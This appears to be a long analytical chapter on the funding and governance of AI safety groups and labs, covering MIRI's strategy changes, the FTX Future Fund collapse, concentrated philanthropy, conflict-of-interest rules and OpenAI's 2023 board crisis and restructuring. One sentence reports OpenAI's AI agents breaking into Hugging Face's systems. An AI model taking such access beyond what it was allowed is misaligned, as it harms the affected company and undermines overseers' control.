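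Anthropic's founders knew before they began that staying at the frontier would soon cost more than a few sympathetic billionaires could pay. They had discovered the scaling laws and watched the computation in the largest models grow tenfold each year, so they could not claim, as OpenAI could in 2017, that the cost surprised them. They seem to have assumed that they could take ordinary investors' money without adopting those investors' aims.

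Google bought a stake in Anthropic for about $300 million, according to press reports in February 2023. Amazon announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion, and in October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI because they distrusted it, were now taking money from Google, the company OpenAI's founders had set out to stop from winning. Amazon's commitments have since grown to as much as $33 billion, by Augment's count.

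The founders got better terms than OpenAI had in 2019, because Anthropic had two competing cloud suppliers instead of one exclusive provider. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. But Amazon and Google had both tied their cloud and AI plans to Anthropic's models, as Martin Cid Magazine's *Anthropic files to go public* notes, and both wanted strong models to offer their customers soon. Competition between them would not have protected Anthropic if it had wanted to delay a model for a year, because the delay would have disappointed both.

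## 2000 to 2026: nonprofits and donors whose plans or funds failed

Organizations that don't sell AI models have no customers or cloud partners to satisfy, but they still need workable plans and funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has replaced its main plan about five times since 2000. Other groups kept their plans but lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Many safety groups may soon depend on donations from people who own shares in Anthropic, a company some of those groups are supposed to evaluate.

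### MIRI's first reversal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded what is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky first examined how to make such an AI friendly to people, he concluded that he had been completely wrong, because an AI could be extremely good at reaching its goals without having goals that anyone else would want. Around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

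Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument, since there was no advanced AI to test. He concluded that the institute's original plan was itself a threat. The institute could reverse course easily because it had few employees and nothing to sell, and it gave up little except about three years of work. This account comes from the institute itself, two decades later, and it reflects well on the founder.

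From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in clear thinking and in risks to human survival. In 2013 it turned to mathematics. MIRI doesn't attribute this change to a failure, and the change looks more like the next stage of the same plan.

The new research, called agent foundations, was about how an ideal reasoner should behave when it is part of the world it reasons about. The usual mathematical model puts the agent outside its environment, with one fixed channel for receiving information and another for acting, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, so someone could copy, alter or switch off the system. MIRI's researchers thought that they were confused about such basic questions, and that this confusion would be dangerous in a very capable system.

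### Research that outsiders could not read

Developers train systems such as Claude by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the system's answers improve. Nobody designs the result in detail or fully understands it. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different foundation for AI that would make a system's thinking transparent from the start. Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* brought MIRI's announcement of this work to a wider audience in November 2018. MIRI kept most of the work private, partly because it feared that its results would help others build dangerous systems.

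MIRI had assumed that a small team could find such a foundation before others built powerful AI by ordinary methods, and this assumption failed. In December 2019 MIRI still reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They thought they were working to a deadline, so slow progress was a reason to give up even if the idea was sound.

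Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out a good idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The difference matters because others should retry a good idea that was carried out badly, but not a wrong theory. Outside researchers could not determine which it was because MIRI had not published the work. The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year came from other research programs and included Cartesian frames, a new way of drawing the boundary between an agent and its environment.

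MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though this also paid for other research. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. It also decided against a formal winter fundraiser, saying it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid. That is creditable, since an organization that cared mainly about its own survival would probably have raised the money first and admitted the failure later. But MIRI could afford to wait, because it had already received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

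### From research to a campaign for a halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the institute had since become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time.

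The hope arose when MIRI's assumption that the public and politicians would dismiss its warnings proved wrong. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind then signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. When MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday was.

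MIRI could hardly have arranged any of these events except the article, so they are better evidence than its private judgment of its own research. They showed that people would listen, but not that governments would stop a profitable industry. Bourgon acknowledged that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to, although nobody could measure these probabilities.

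In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI's new objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI does not want the shutdown to last forever, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI. It has therefore kept one part of its founders' ambition but changed its view of when to pursue it.

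The institute also produced a policy paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which compared an international halt with three other courses: a national American project, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. In their judgment, a halt carried low risks of losing control, misuse and war, while each alternative carried a high risk of at least one of these. They also wrote that a halt would be difficult to implement and was not a complete strategy.

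The change was difficult for MIRI, which had recruited people for technical research and now needed them to persuade politicians. One of its staff, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a note to the strategy update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term, and that the organization would achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later, no government has agreed to a halt, so her doubts about the timing look right. By publishing her objection beside the plan, MIRI came close to what Argyris and Schön meant by testing assumptions in public.

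MIRI's charitable status also restricted its political work. Its finances were sound, however. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves and dropped its plan to hold its first formal fundraiser since 2019.

### The Future Fund's collapse

Several other nonprofits still believed in their plans when their donor failed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was a leading supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In February 2022 his foundation started the Future Fund, which supported AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million in 262 grants and investments. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honor many of its commitments.

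Groups that had hired people or signed leases because they expected a promised FTX grant had to find the money elsewhere. FTX's bankruptcy estate also tried to recover money from groups that had already received grants, in order to repay customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's projects, later agreed to repay about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, announced that it would return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

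Anthropic, by contrast, kept the money that FTX had invested, partly for legal reasons. FTX had received shares in return, which its bankruptcy estate could sell. A nonprofit gives a donor nothing that creditors can sell, so bankruptcy law makes a gift easier to recover. In this case, an investment was much safer to accept than a donation, although donations are usually thought to leave an organization freer.

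The fund had also encouraged people to leave other jobs and start new safety groups. If 100 groups share $100 million a year, for example, they get an average of $1 million each. If a new donor adds another $100 million a year and 60 more groups start up, the average rises to $1.25 million. When that donor disappears, 160 groups share the original $100 million, and the average falls to $625,000. The actual numbers are unknown, but a temporary donor can leave a field worse off in this way even if no group has to return any money.

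The field wrongly assumed that a donor who shared its aims would be reliable. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit for wild animal research, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They have found this hard to do in AI safety.

### One foundation behind most of the field

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. On November 18, 2025, it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, partly because it wanted to advise more donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014.

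In early 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Many of the groups it supported got about 80% of their budgets from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". Such a nonprofit has no customers to fall back on and usually cannot borrow, so it is at least as exposed as a laboratory that buys 80% of its computing power from one supplier.

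According to Todd, Good Ventures had also recently stopped funding Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might have feelings, and organizations close to the rationalist community, including MIRI. He guessed that these groups could seek only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that in one grant round he helped judge, they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did.

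Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that much of the field's funding came from the foundation and Good Ventures, and says that other donors could correct the foundation's blind spots. As an example, it says the foundation was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable. It also reports that many of the foundation's top grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any single source. A dollar from another donor can therefore let such a group accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures.

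Funding has remained concentrated since then. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025, almost three-quarters of the listed total. The next largest funders were Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, at $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn funds, at $35 million. The digest forecasts that Coefficient Giving's grants will grow to $1 billion in 2026 but that its share will fall to about 56% because other funders are growing faster. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also gives the $1 billion figure.

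The new donors do not make the field much more independent of AI companies. One of the largest is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds a stake in OpenAI and is expected to give $250 million. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so his grants do not come solely from his Anthropic investment. But funders supported mainly by these two men provided almost four-fifths of the money the digest counts for 2025.

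### Anthropic's shares as a source of grants

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. These pledges were worth roughly $38 billion in March 2026, when Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* examined them. At the price of Anthropic's public offering in November, they were worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. Giving 1% of the founders' pledges to AI safety in a single year would exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on the field in 2026.

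Most of this money has not arrived. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Several of the founders and staff have signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, but Transformer notes that the pledge is not legally binding and that much of the money may go to global health or other causes. The company's own contribution costs investors money, and they may come to resent it. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective shareholders included a large non-cash expense for charity.

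The amounts also depend on the share price. A 10% fall would take about $11 billion off the founders' pledges, or 28 times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. A safety group that expects to depend on these gifts has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even if no donor asks it for anything. If the group campaigned for a law that halved the company's value, that law would also halve the fund that might have paid its staff. Stan (2026) makes a similar point in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* about Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares.

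A pledge to donate shares makes an employee's motives less selfish but leaves most of the incentive to want the share price to rise. An employee who plans to give away $10 million in shares may want the price to rise more than a colleague who plans to buy a house, because she thinks the money will save lives.

Moskovitz has done more than most to avoid profiting from Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025. The couple can no longer get richer from the shares. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check which groups it supports or whether any of them judge Anthropic.

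### Conflict-of-interest rules

Anthropic recognizes the conflict and, in its February 2026 safety policy, requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, led the drafting of that policy. He wrote soon afterwards that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer asked what donations those nonprofits would accept and found that their rules differed widely.

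| Organization | Work | Rule in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Supports journalists and publishes Transformer | Refuses money from frontier developers and, for now, their employees |
| Epoch AI | Measures progress in AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
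| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from frontier developers' employees |

As written, METR's rule would let it take money from an Anthropic engineer who had nothing to do with its reviews, though METR said it had been much stricter in practice and had turned donations down. Tarbell's rule covers ordinary employees too, so it refuses gifts even from junior Anthropic staff. But the main funder of Tarbell's publication, Transformer, is Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donor was an early Anthropic investor. Transformer discloses this in the article.

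None of the rules in the table covers money that passes through an intermediary. If 50 employees give to a fund that supports 30 groups, no single gift looks like a payment from Anthropic to the groups that judge it. The groups would still know where the money came from, and the fund's managers would know what the donors liked. A rule against employees' gifts would miss this money unless it also covered funds that receive most of their money from one company's shares.

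### Whether money has changed what groups say

No public case shows that a grant from Anthropic's staff or early investors made a group soften its criticism of the company. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Large foundations reject most applicants, for many reasons, so the refusal is not evidence of that motive. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, said when it listed its shares that the company and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", so not all of its early investors want grantees to avoid criticizing it.

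The clearest case of a donor limiting what a group could do is Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety laws. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed in April 2026 that the gift came with that restriction, which neither side had disclosed. Several news organizations had assumed that the money was paying for campaigns. The restriction does not seem to have protected Anthropic from criticism. Outsiders can misunderstand a donor's terms for months, so the absence of known demands in other cases is only mildly reassuring.

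Some critics have spoken out despite the prospect of money. Nolan reports that prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its offering, when the possible gifts were larger than ever. But those who spoke out may have been the ones who least expected a grant, and nobody can count those who kept quiet. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that employees who share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest will tend to support similar groups without planning to. Its author accepts that some employees will fund the company's opponents and treats the overall effect as something to test. The months after the spring of 2027 will provide a much better test than anything so far.

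### Do nonprofits drift less?

MIRI does fairly well on the four questions for telling drift from learning. It wrote down its hopes for the 2017 research before it announced that they had failed. Some of its evidence for the turn to policy came from outside the organization. None of its five changes looks like an attempt to raise more money, and after getting most of its 2020 income from Open Philanthropy, it chose a more radical strategy than those of the foundation's typical grantees. MIRI is weakest on oversight, because no independent body had both the power to refuse the changes and enough information to judge them, especially while the research was secret.

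MIRI had nothing to sell, but that did not protect it from every kind of error. Merton's officials lost sight of what their rules were for without any profit motive. Since 2003 MIRI has repeatedly revised its theory of change but kept the same basic threat model, that smarter-than-human AI is lethal unless someone first solves a very hard problem. Its leaders took each failure as further evidence of how hard the problem is. They may well be right, but an organization attached to its own pessimism would have behaved in much the same way.

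Donors can also change the balance of views in a field without any organization changing its position. Suppose ten groups have 20 employees each, and five of them want a halt while the other five help companies test their models. If new donors pay for the other five to triple their staff, 300 people will work with companies and 100 will argue for a halt. The share of the field arguing for a halt will have fallen from half to a quarter. Tremblay Boire's concept of programmatic drift does not cover this shift, because it applies to one organization at a time.

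Good Ventures' decisions have probably had this kind of effect, since the groups it dropped had to meet a higher standard to get funding elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, was receiving no money from Open Philanthropy in early 2025, according to Todd. The Center may have felt free to attack Anthropic because it had no such funding to lose, or its independence may have discouraged the foundation from funding it. The timing is consistent with both explanations. MIRI had enough reserves to continue without its former main donor, but most small groups do not. Coefficient Giving's advice to find a second source of money is sound for those groups, but it will do less for their independence if that source is Anthropic's staff.

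## 2023 to 2026: OpenAI's board loses control and the company is restructured

MIRI could change its strategy freely but had no power over the companies it feared. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a leading frontier developer, at least on paper. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and on November 17, 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later they agreed to take him back. Over the next two years OpenAI closed the team it had set up to control superhuman AI and replaced its investors' capped returns with ordinary shares.

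### Altman's dismissal and return

The nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three directors from outside the company. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explained the board's unusual legal position. Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to its shareholders, who can vote them out, but OpenAI's directors owed theirs to the nonprofit's mission, and investors could not remove them. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

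The four directors other than Altman and Brockman decided to dismiss Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no examples. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did. Brockman, who chaired the board, had not known about the meeting. The other directors removed him from the board, and he resigned from the company.

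The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She tried to bring Altman and Brockman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. By Monday more than 700 of about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Microsoft offered every OpenAI employee a job at the same pay.

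Helen Toner, an outside director, thought that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled her saying something to that effect, and said the directors had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend. Toner was treating the company as a means, as its founding documents required, whereas Basil O'Connor had treated his polio charity as an end in itself. But if the directors had stood firm and the staff had moved to Microsoft, the staff would have continued the same work with no nonprofit above them. The directors might have lost their control of the technology without making anyone safer.

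On November 21, 2023, the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat. In messages that OpenAI published, Altman told the staff that the company had not lost any employees or customers. The old directors won two concessions in the negotiations, which were that neither Altman nor Brockman would return to the board at first and that the new directors would agree to an outside review. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

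### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses these events to argue that OpenAI had protected itself against the wrong people. Shareholders usually influence a company by suing its directors, voting them out or campaigning against them, and OpenAI's structure blocked all of these. It did nothing to restrain the superstakeholders, in this case the employees and Microsoft. They had power that ordinary shareholders lack, because the engineers could stop working and Microsoft could withhold its computers.

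Equity also changes what employees want. An employee who receives only a salary prefers a stable company, since she gains little if it does very well and loses her job if it fails. If she also owns shares, she gains much more from success, so she has more reason to favor risky growth. A supplier that expects only to be paid for its services has much the same preference for stability as the salaried employee. OpenAI could hardly have avoided the problem by paying everyone in cash, because startups have little cash and AI researchers are expensive.

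In November 2023, OpenAI's employees were expecting to sell some of their shares soon. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy them at a price that valued the company at $80 billion or more, up from $29 billion earlier that year. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, after the board dismissed Altman, outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering whether to value their OpenAI shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024, three months after Altman returned.

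Microsoft's power over OpenAI came mostly from its computers. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Microsoft also had something to lose, since its share price fell when the news broke. But it could hire OpenAI's staff and keep running the models it had licensed, while OpenAI had no other cloud provider.

The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside the company. Its account fits the events well, but so do some others.

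### Other explanations for the board's defeat

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but in a hurry, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

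The directors who commissioned this review had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and they published only a summary. Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024). Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. If so, the review separated trust from safety too sharply, because directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is building and how it tests it.

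WilmerHale's account of the board's haste is still a serious alternative to the superstakeholder argument. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who would not tell them what he had done wrong. Many might have accepted the dismissal if the directors had given specific, documented reasons, even with a share sale pending. The directors could also have prepared Microsoft for the dismissal, or at least found an interim chief executive who agreed with them.

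Employees sometimes revolt over the firing of a popular boss even when they own no startup shares. In 2014 the directors of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, fired its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Employees walked out, shelves emptied, and the owners eventually sold him control of the company. Market Basket had a generous profit-sharing plan, so money may have played a part, but no employee stood to gain a large windfall.

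Data on whether employees with more shares to sell signed the letter sooner would help distinguish these explanations, but none are public. More than nine in ten employees signed, and they must have included recent hires with little to sell, so greed alone seems unlikely to explain the signatures.

Poor communication probably explains much of the anger, and the pending sale gave employees another reason to want a quick return to normal. But the anger mattered because the company could not run without these employees, who could all leave together for Microsoft. That would have been true even if OpenAI had paid them entirely in cash. This supports the chapter's claim that OpenAI's structure protected it only from shareholders, but weakens its claim that equity was a major cause of the board's defeat. A safety organization that stopped giving its staff shares would still be exposed to a similar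 revolt.

### The safety teams

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to learn within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

The phrase "secured to date" meant that OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power, 20% of what it had in 2023, so the team's share would fall as the company grew. If OpenAI's total computing power tripled every year, it could have kept the promise in full while giving the team under 7% of the total in 2024, about 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026.

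OpenAI does not seem to have given its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received that share and that managers repeatedly turned down requests for much smaller amounts. OpenAI closed the team and said it was spreading the members across its research groups to integrate the work more deeply. Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar research.

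In September 2024 OpenAI created a smaller Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. The team did not directly replace Superalignment, which had done technical research. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment too, in February 2026, and called the change a routine reorganization. It made Achiam its "chief futurist" and moved the team's six or seven members to other groups, where it said they would do similar work.

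OpenAI's explanation could be right, since safety researchers who sit with the engineers training a model may influence it more than a separate team whose papers the engineers don't read. The experience of the Bolivian lender Los Andes gives this design some support, though the French companies Battilana studied did well with separate roles.

Journalists were able to ask whether Superalignment had received its promised 20% of computing power. Once the researchers are spread across a dozen groups, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much computing power goes to safety, or who would complain if the amount fell. Closing two teams doesn't prove that OpenAI does less safety work, but the first closure followed a broken promise of resources, which makes the official account of it harder to accept.

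### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. The company planned only one product, a safe superintelligence, and the founders said they would sell nothing until they had built it. They also said their business model would protect safety work from "short-term commercial pressures". Their theory of change was close to the one OpenAI's founders had held in 2015, but investors instead of donors would fund the work.

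Investors accepted these terms, giving the company $1 billion within three months and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had no revenue. A famous researcher could still raise billions without promising a product soon, which OpenAI's leaders had not tried on this scale. Sutskever argued that the money would go further than it seemed to, because larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers.

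The company released nothing through 2025, as planned, but other parts of the plan weakened. Meta tried to buy the company that year, and when Sutskever refused, Meta hired its chief executive, Gross. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might not go straight to superintelligence after all, because development could take longer than he had expected and people would understand powerful AI better if they could see it at work.

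The second reason is about safety, and it might be right. OpenAI had long given the same reason for releasing its models gradually. Sutskever announced his doubts before he had a product to defend, which counts in his favor. But his investors will eventually want a return, and they would prefer a change toward earlier releases over any other.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's leaders were considering a new structure well before the board crisis. A January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, records that in February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft to address the "challenges" of having a nonprofit in charge. One objective was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". The crisis may have made the change more urgent, but it can't have been the original reason for it.

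The total profit that Microsoft could take had also been growing. In 2019 it accepted a limit of $20 billion on its first $1 billion, or 20 times its money. The limit on the $10 billion it invested in 2023 began at $60 billion, or six times its money, but was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. If those increases compounded, the limit would reach $149 billion by January 2029. The limit per dollar invested started lower than in 2019, but OpenAI would have to earn far more before the nonprofit received the excess.

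In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health and education, but would no longer control the company. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares.

Former employees, law professors and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton objected to the restructuring in an open letter to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. These officials enforce the purposes of charities. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only one way to do so. If the nonprofit sold its control of the technology,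 the letter argued, it would give up its main means of achieving that purpose, and no amount of money for other charities could make up for the loss. The signers wanted the attorneys general to enforce this distinction between means and ends, which Herbert Simon found hard to draw.

OpenAI backed down in May 2025 after talks with both offices and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described this as leaving Altman "only partway toward his goal". The signers objected in a second Not For Private Gain letter that the new company's directors would no longer have to put the mission above investors' interests. A public benefit corporation only has to balance the two.

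### What the nonprofit kept and gave up

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

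The Foundation alone appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, however few shares it owns. Some accounts nevertheless treat its 26% stake as a measure of control. Ebrahim writes that the nonprofit's board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*), which is legally wrong.

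The nonprofit gave up money, and it gave up the most if profits turn out to be very large, which was the case the founders had cared about. According to court testimony, the original profit cap was more than $250 billion in total, and any profits beyond it would have gone to the nonprofit. The table compares that arrangement, assuming a cap of exactly $250 billion, to a plain 26% share, and it ignores the warrant.

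| Profits OpenAI eventually distributes | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but far worse if AGI produces wealth on the scale the founders imagined. The real gap is smaller than in the table, because each new investment had raised the total cap and the warrant would pay out in the table's last case. With a $500 billion cap, for example, the two arrangements would give the Foundation the same amount at a total value of about $676 billion.

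The founders' other safeguard, keeping AGI out of the investors' hands, had become hard to apply. OpenAI and Microsoft may have agreed to define AGI in their contract as a product that makes $100 billion in profit, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. A profit target does not measure whether a system can do intellectual work as well as a person, let alone whether it is dangerous. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and until 2032 Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would include models built after that point.

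### The attorneys general's conditions

The two attorneys general let the restructuring proceed on conditions, several of which concern safety.

- When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can order changes to reduce a risk, and can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.
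- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the company's. A second Foundation director was to give up a vote on the company's board within a year.
- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The first condition partly addresses the concern in the second open letter. On safety questions, it restores the mission's priority over profit, which a public benefit corporation does not otherwise require, but someone has to decide what counts as a safety question. Suppose the company wants to cut its testing from eight weeks to two. The directors must ignore the revenue from an earlier release if they class this as a safety question, but they can weigh that revenue against the mission if they class it as scheduling.

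Ebrahim found the overlap between the boards harder to accept. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of its directors were supervising themselves. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids fragmented governance. That is an advantage, since the old directors' distance from the company seems to have contributed to their mistakes in 2023. But directors who share responsibility for the company's growth are less likely to order it to stop.

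He preferred other models. When Health Net, a nonprofit health plan in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation. The same proportion of OpenAI would have been worth about $400 billion. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* is a public benefit corporation that belongs to a nonprofit institute. But neither had to raise nearly as much money as OpenAI. Two months after the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, which it might not have made for a small minority of the shares.

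None of these conditions changes the balance of power that defeated the directors in 2023. Employees and Microsoft now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and OpenAI still cannot replace its researchers. If Kolter's committee blocked a profitable model and several hundred employees threatened to leave, the directors would face much the same choice as before. Unlike Toner and McCauley, they could cite a specific legal duty under a rule that public officials had approved. The outcome would still depend on how many employees agreed that the model was dangerous.

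The Foundation's directors and the attorneys general could both have refused OpenAI's restructuring, which is a stronger check than one might expect. The directors approved it unanimously, but most had joined after the 2023 crisis, which showed that directors who resist can lose their seats. The attorneys general, who had legal power over the company and no shares in it, made OpenAI give up its plan to end nonprofit control. The other changes to OpenAI's structure since 2019 have all made it easier to raise capital.

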